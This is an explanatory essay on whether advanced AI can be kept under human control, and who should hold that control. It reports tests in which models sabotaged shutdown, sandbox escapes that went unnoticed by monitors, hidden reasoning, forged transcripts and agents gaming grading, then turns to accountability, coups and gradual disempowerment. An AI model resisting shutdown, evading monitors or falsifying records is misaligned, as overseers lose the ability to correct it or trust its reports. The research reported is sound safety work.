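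The robot in the game has precise beliefs about what people value, and its designer can adjust them. Another, more practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to give a large language model such beliefs or check that it has them.

### The rules developers publish, and whether models follow them

Developers instead write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. Microsoft AI's draft code of September 2026, for example, includes a rule against resisting correction or shutdown. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's published rules also say its models must never resist being shut down. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets them object openly, but not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent a correction.

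Anthropic's rule is meant to hold even when a model is confident that it is right. In the off-switch game, a system with that confidence has no reason to defer to people. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Models that reliably followed the rule would defer even when confident, but a published rule describes only what the developer intended.

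Tests suggest that AI models often, but not always, allow themselves to be shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Many of the models may therefore have been confused about their priorities rather than trying to survive. But Palisade later found that some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

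Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are harder to test because they often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that accepts shutdown under those conditions may be reliably correctable, or it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

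### Can people still see what the models are doing?

If tests before release can't settle the matter, people have to watch what a model does in use. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. Monitors, which are usually AI models themselves, read an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down before acting, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

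*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives some of AISI's figures on how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss this work. AISI gave models competition maths problems, did not let them show their working, and rated each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40.

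Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models in ordinary use do this without being asked.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

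The 45% excludes the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The refusals are reassuring about the model's disposition, but they also illustrate Yampolskiy's point about explicit control, because the safer response was to disobey the order.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and later training can make it better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

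Agents can also tamper with the records people use afterwards. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from OpenAI's 2026 incident, and could not rule out having missed better forgeries. This affects ISO/IEC's first condition, because an operator who reads a falsified record does not know the system's state.

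Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It describes frontier models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". AISI's sandbox monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, so its 45% failure rate shouldn't be assumed to apply to the best monitoring available. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing it out.

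### How worried researchers are

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's agents fit this description when they went looking for the answers to a test.

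Christiano does not share Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved. He adds that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it might persuade everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems. Someone can think the problem can be solved and still expect a disaster if companies build the systems before anyone solves it.

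The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. They argue that people can limit that power by restricting the system's access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, even if they can't match its abilities. They also expect businesses to want these limits, because an agent that nobody can control is a bad product. The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument about businesses, since OpenAI had commercial reasons to contain its agents and still overlooked basic precautions. But the incidents don't refute the argument about power, because the agents got out through access that a more careful company might have removed.

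Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, and concluded that much of today's oversight is likely to erode unless developers act to preserve it. The lead author, Jordan Taylor, personally thought that people currently had "pretty decent oversight", but he wrote this before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. METR later judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their abilities were limited, so its judgement offers little reassurance about more capable models.

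The evidence as of late 2026 therefore supports neither extreme. People have stopped every publicly known incident, and ordinary precautions would have prevented or shortened several of them, as Bryson and Theodorou would expect. But those precautions depend partly on seeing what a system is doing, which is becoming harder as systems become more capable.

### What would count against each view

Yampolskiy wants a rigorous argument that the control problem has a solution, and says he found none in the literature. His claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled covers every possible design, so one superintelligence that people could prove to be both safe and under their control would refute it. A good safety record would not refute it, since a system that had behaved well for 20 years might still fail the next day. This makes his claim very hard to test before anyone builds a superintelligence.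 The weaker claim that people will not control such systems well enough is easier to test and matters more for policy.

Bryson and Theodorou do not say what would change their minds, but their view implies that developers who restrict their systems and are held accountable for them should be able to keep control. OpenAI's incident is weak evidence against this, because the company wasn't running its monitors on those tests. The evidence would be much stronger if an agent escaped from a developer that had limited the agent's access, run its monitors and acted promptly on every alert.

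Control by disposition would look doubtful if a model with clear instructions and no reason to suspect a test repeatedly prevented its own shutdown. A model allowing its shutdown would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because researchers can't be sure whether it suspected a test. Christiano's warning has a time limit, so three years of widespread use of more capable agents without a serious takeover attempt would count against it, although good precautions or luck might also explain that outcome.

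AISI's measurements could shift opinion sooner, because AISI can repeat them on each new model. If later models escaped less often, or went back to writing down their reasoning on hard problems, pessimists would have to explain why greater capability had not made control harder. As of December 2026, AISI had seen no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

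## Who should hold the control, and is more of it always better?

Even if people can keep advanced AI under control, the results depend on who holds that control and what they use it for. Control over ranking software can help a hospital correct errors and treat patients more fairly, but it can also help a dictator find dissidents faster. The philosopher Sven Nyholm's *A new control problem?* (2022) questions the assumption, made in much of the debate about AI, that having control is good and losing it is bad.

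### Kinds of control

A driver controls a car directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger with a chauffeur controls it indirectly by saying where to go. Nyholm also says control can be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control even when tired or in bad weather, but a beginner may not.

In his account, control of a system has at least five parts: the system follows a person's values or instructions, and the person can understand it, monitor it, steer it, and change or stop it. Different people may hold different parts, as with the hospital's ranking software, and then nobody has full control.

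People often want control as a means to something else, such as safety. Nyholm argues that some control is also good in itself. The Stoics saw self-control as a virtue, Kant saw it as part of a person's inner worth, and spectators admire a gymnast's control over her own body. But control over another adult is often bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

Nyholm applies both judgements to AI. When people pursue their own goals through an AI system, the system may extend their agency, which would make controlling it a form of self-control. On this view, a hospital that loses control of its software has failed to control itself, much like someone who drinks too much and loses control of a car. But the software also determines how long patients wait, so by controlling it the hospital also exercises power over other people.

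### If the machine resembles a person

Nyholm sees a dilemma if an AI system is a person or represents one. Losing control of it might be unsafe, but controlling it might amount to controlling a person, or at least symbolise doing so.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a person in the moral sense. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that some machines might become persons because of their abilities, while John Danaher thinks a robot would only need to behave consistently like one. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds and worries more about what a lifelike robot that obeys every order would represent. He advises against giving robots a human form without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

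Symbolism is a good reason to change a robot's appearance, but a weak reason to give up control of it. Nyholm expected computer programs mostly to avoid the problem because they don't look human. Chatbots make this less certain because they talk like people. In 2023, some users of the companion app Replika grieved when an update changed their chatbots' behaviour.

Controlling a system that had interests would be a more serious matter, because it could wrong the system. People could still control it, but there would be limits on how. People may fence in a dog or keep a small child away from a road, but they may not be cruel to either. A developer that thought its model might have interests could stop the model and keep a stored copy instead of deleting it. This would stop the model just as effectively, and the developer could still reverse the decision.

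In a 2023 reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Daniela Vacek defends what Chin and colleagues summarise as limited yet considerable control. She argues that nobody should want complete control over an AI system, because dictating its every step would remove the advantages of using it. Even a jealous partner who wants to choose someone's clothes does not want to decide how often they blink. Control is considerable if it is extensive and robust enough for the situation.

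Vacek also denies that control over other people is always wrong. Employers direct employees and teachers direct pupils, and each role requires some control but also limits it. An employer may check the quality of someone's work but should not interfere with their religion. Similarly, the owner of an emotional support robot could make sure that it is safe and therapeutic, but should not make it harm people.

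The comparison with employment is imperfect, because employees agree to the job and can leave it. Vacek's idea of roles is still useful when the machine is only a tool, because it limits what the controller may do. The hospital may adjust its ranking software to treat patients well, but this gives its managers no right to move a wealthy donor to the top of the list.

### Answering to owners or to those affected

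*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two views of who is entitled to enforce such limits. Under the delegation model, people with power answer to those who gave it to them. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect.

The two models conflict at the World Bank. Governments created and fund the Bank, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted votes. Its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz had to leave after antagonising the US government, and Grant and Keohane consider his departure proper under the delegation model. But in 2000 the Bank called for the "empowerment" of poor people, to make public institutions more accountable to them. If the Bank applied this to itself, it would have to answer to families whose homes a Bank-funded dam would flood, as well as to the US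 Treasury.

The conflict is usually hard to see in national elections, because voters both give a government its power and live under its decisions. An AI company's shareholders, its users and the bystanders it affects are largely different people.

Shareholders delegate power to the company's directors, and can vote them out or sell their shares. But they have less reason to care about harm that the company never has to pay for. Users can take their business elsewhere, which Grant and Keohane call market accountability. Switching is difficult for a hospital that has a ten-year contract and no longer employs nurses who can rank patients. Bystanders have none of these options. Services Australia, for example, had not chosen to deal with the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal.

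Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Its shareholders would gain from the sales, and its users could repair their own systems. But a clinic that never bought the model would face a greater risk that criminals use it to steal patients' records. Under the delegation model alone, the company could satisfy everyone entitled to judge it without considering the clinic.

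Grant and Keohane point out that no group representative of the world's population ever authorised multinational firms to act, so someone who looks only at delegation may overlook how little these firms answer to outsiders. But giving a say to everyone affected is impractical, because anyone who buys petrol could then take part in meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. There is also no worldwide public with the authority to decide who gets a say. In surveys from the 1990s, only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world as a whole.

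Bystanders can sometimes sue a company or damage its reputation. In the late 1990s activists criticised Nike over working conditions at its contractors, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. But Grant and Keohane stress that accountability operates after the event. Checks and balances require someone else's consent beforehand. In the United States, for example, impeachment holds a president to account, while the president's veto is a check on Congress. When a harm can't be undone, the people at risk need a check as well as a way to hold someone to account afterwards.

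### The case for democratic control

Elected governments can provide such checks. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that citizens should have a say in where and why people use AI. Accountability comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and it can miss damage that no single decision caused. In Kentucky, officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers did not regain the skills they had lost.

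The weak form of democratic control covers only the state's own use of AI. The government must disclose its systems, use them under laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and accept a supervisor independent of the executive. A police force, for example, would need a law that specifically allowed face recognition before it could buy it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes the idea of a separate supervisor from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a branch of government based on this idea, can censure and audit officials.

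Governments often fall short of even this form. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of their AI systems, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that many entries lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

The strong form also covers private companies' AI and gives the people affected by that AI a say in how it is used. A national citizens' assembly would decide the general purposes for which organisations may use AI, and other bodies would make binding rules for particular sectors. The body for elderly care might include representatives of older people, care workers, managers and people who care for someone at home. Warehouse workers could help supervise how their employer tracks the work, and might persuade it to track parcels instead of them.

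One objection is that most citizens know too little about AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that citizens would choose values and purposes, not training data or measures of accuracy, and could question experts who disagree with one another. This approach works well for deciding whether social workers should use AI to predict child abuse, but less well when a value judgement depends on a technical one, such as whether a monitor is reliable enough to let AI agents work unsupervised.

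Speed is a harder problem, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons says little about it. The national assembly would meet at regular intervals to consider whether new technology required new rules. If it met every two years, a laboratory that released a model every three months would release eight between meetings. The assembly could set general limits and let a regulator apply them quickly, but the regulator would then make many of the important choices.

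Borders also limit democratic control. One country's assembly has little power over foreign developers and doesn't represent the foreigners its own developers affect. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes international forums but expects that making their decisions binding would be difficult. Countries could also refuse AI systems produced in harmful ways abroad, although large markets have more influence than small ones. Grant and Keohane warn that relying on domestic democracy could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since rich countries are generally more democratic. Voters in a rich country might control its AI companies closely and still let them impose risks on people elsewhere.

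### Seized by a few or lost by degrees

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. A leader could do without that help by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could have staff train secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking.

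This could happen without anyone losing control of an AI system, and the danger grows as systems become better at following orders. Military robots that fully met both of ISO/IEC's conditions for controllability could be more useful to a dictator than unreliable ones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to keep workers healthy and content. According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit's team wants people to measure this loss, prevent AI from gaining too much influence and strengthen their own.

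Competition could lead organizations to hand control to AI through a series of reasonable decisions, even if nobody chose or wanted the overall result. Suppose one of ten competing hospitals lets AI manage its staff and budget, which cuts its costs by a tenth. The other nine do the same to avoid losing patients. Years later, none of the hospitals employs managers who could take the work back.

No country has yet experienced either outcome in full, so the case for taking them seriously rests mainly on argument. Planning for both is hard because a remedy for one can worsen the other.

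| Remedy | Effect on the risk that a few people seize control | Effect on the risk that people lose it by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| One authority can slow or pause all advanced AI | Rises, because whoever captures the authority gains great power | Falls, because the authority can relieve competitive pressure |
| Many rival organisations have equally capable AI | Falls, because they can resist one another | Rises, because each has to keep up with the others |
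| AI systems obey every order from the person in charge | Rises, because that person no longer needs willing helpers | Falls, because people make the final decisions |
| AI systems refuse orders that they judge illegal | Falls, because a coup needs such orders | Rises, because AI systems decide what counts as illegal |

Governments might reduce both risks by dividing authority among several officials without dividing the work among competitors. Suppose five officials oversee advanced AI, any one of them can pause it for a month, and four must agree to use it for something dangerous. If each official independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least four are corrupt is about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 10 for a single official. But there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupt and could misuse the power to pause, perhaps to extract favours. The officials must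 also be independent, because five people appointed by one president for their loyalty would offer little more protection than one.

### The dispute of November 2026

Executives at leading AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about how much to leave to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed sources who said that many people at Anthropic think humans should let a superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Supporters of this view cited self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

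Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

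Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had mixed views on letting AI do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that some uses might need to slow or stop, for instance to give people time to adapt to job losses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his previous remarks.

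Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference, he also called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him against the slogans, according to Constantin. Suleyman later told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, 2026, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*).

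Amodei and Altman therefore largely agree that AI should not govern people. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but some cases fall between the two. Ranking emergency patients is a task, but it also involves deciding whose need comes first. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems decide to reward, perhaps guided by human values. That would be closer to governing than to completing a task.

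Handing over one task after another could also lead to gradual disempowerment, even if no one gives up governance. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September. In a related objection to Altman, the programming teacher Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* that software developers who refuse to use AI lose jobs and promotions to colleagues who use it, so their freedom to refuse means little.

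In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) criticises Amodei's appeal to "legitimate democratic processes", because nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. This is a strong objection under the participation model, since investors cannot consent on everyone else's behalf. Lovely also believes that people would reject the project if they could vote on it, but no country has tested this prediction.

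According to 凤凰网's summary, Amodei thinks society, governments, companies and individuals should make these decisions together. This would require institutions that can decide in time. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's political and social systems were mature enough to wield the power that AI would bring. Meanwhile, companies make some of these decisions alone whenever they release a product that does more without asking its users.
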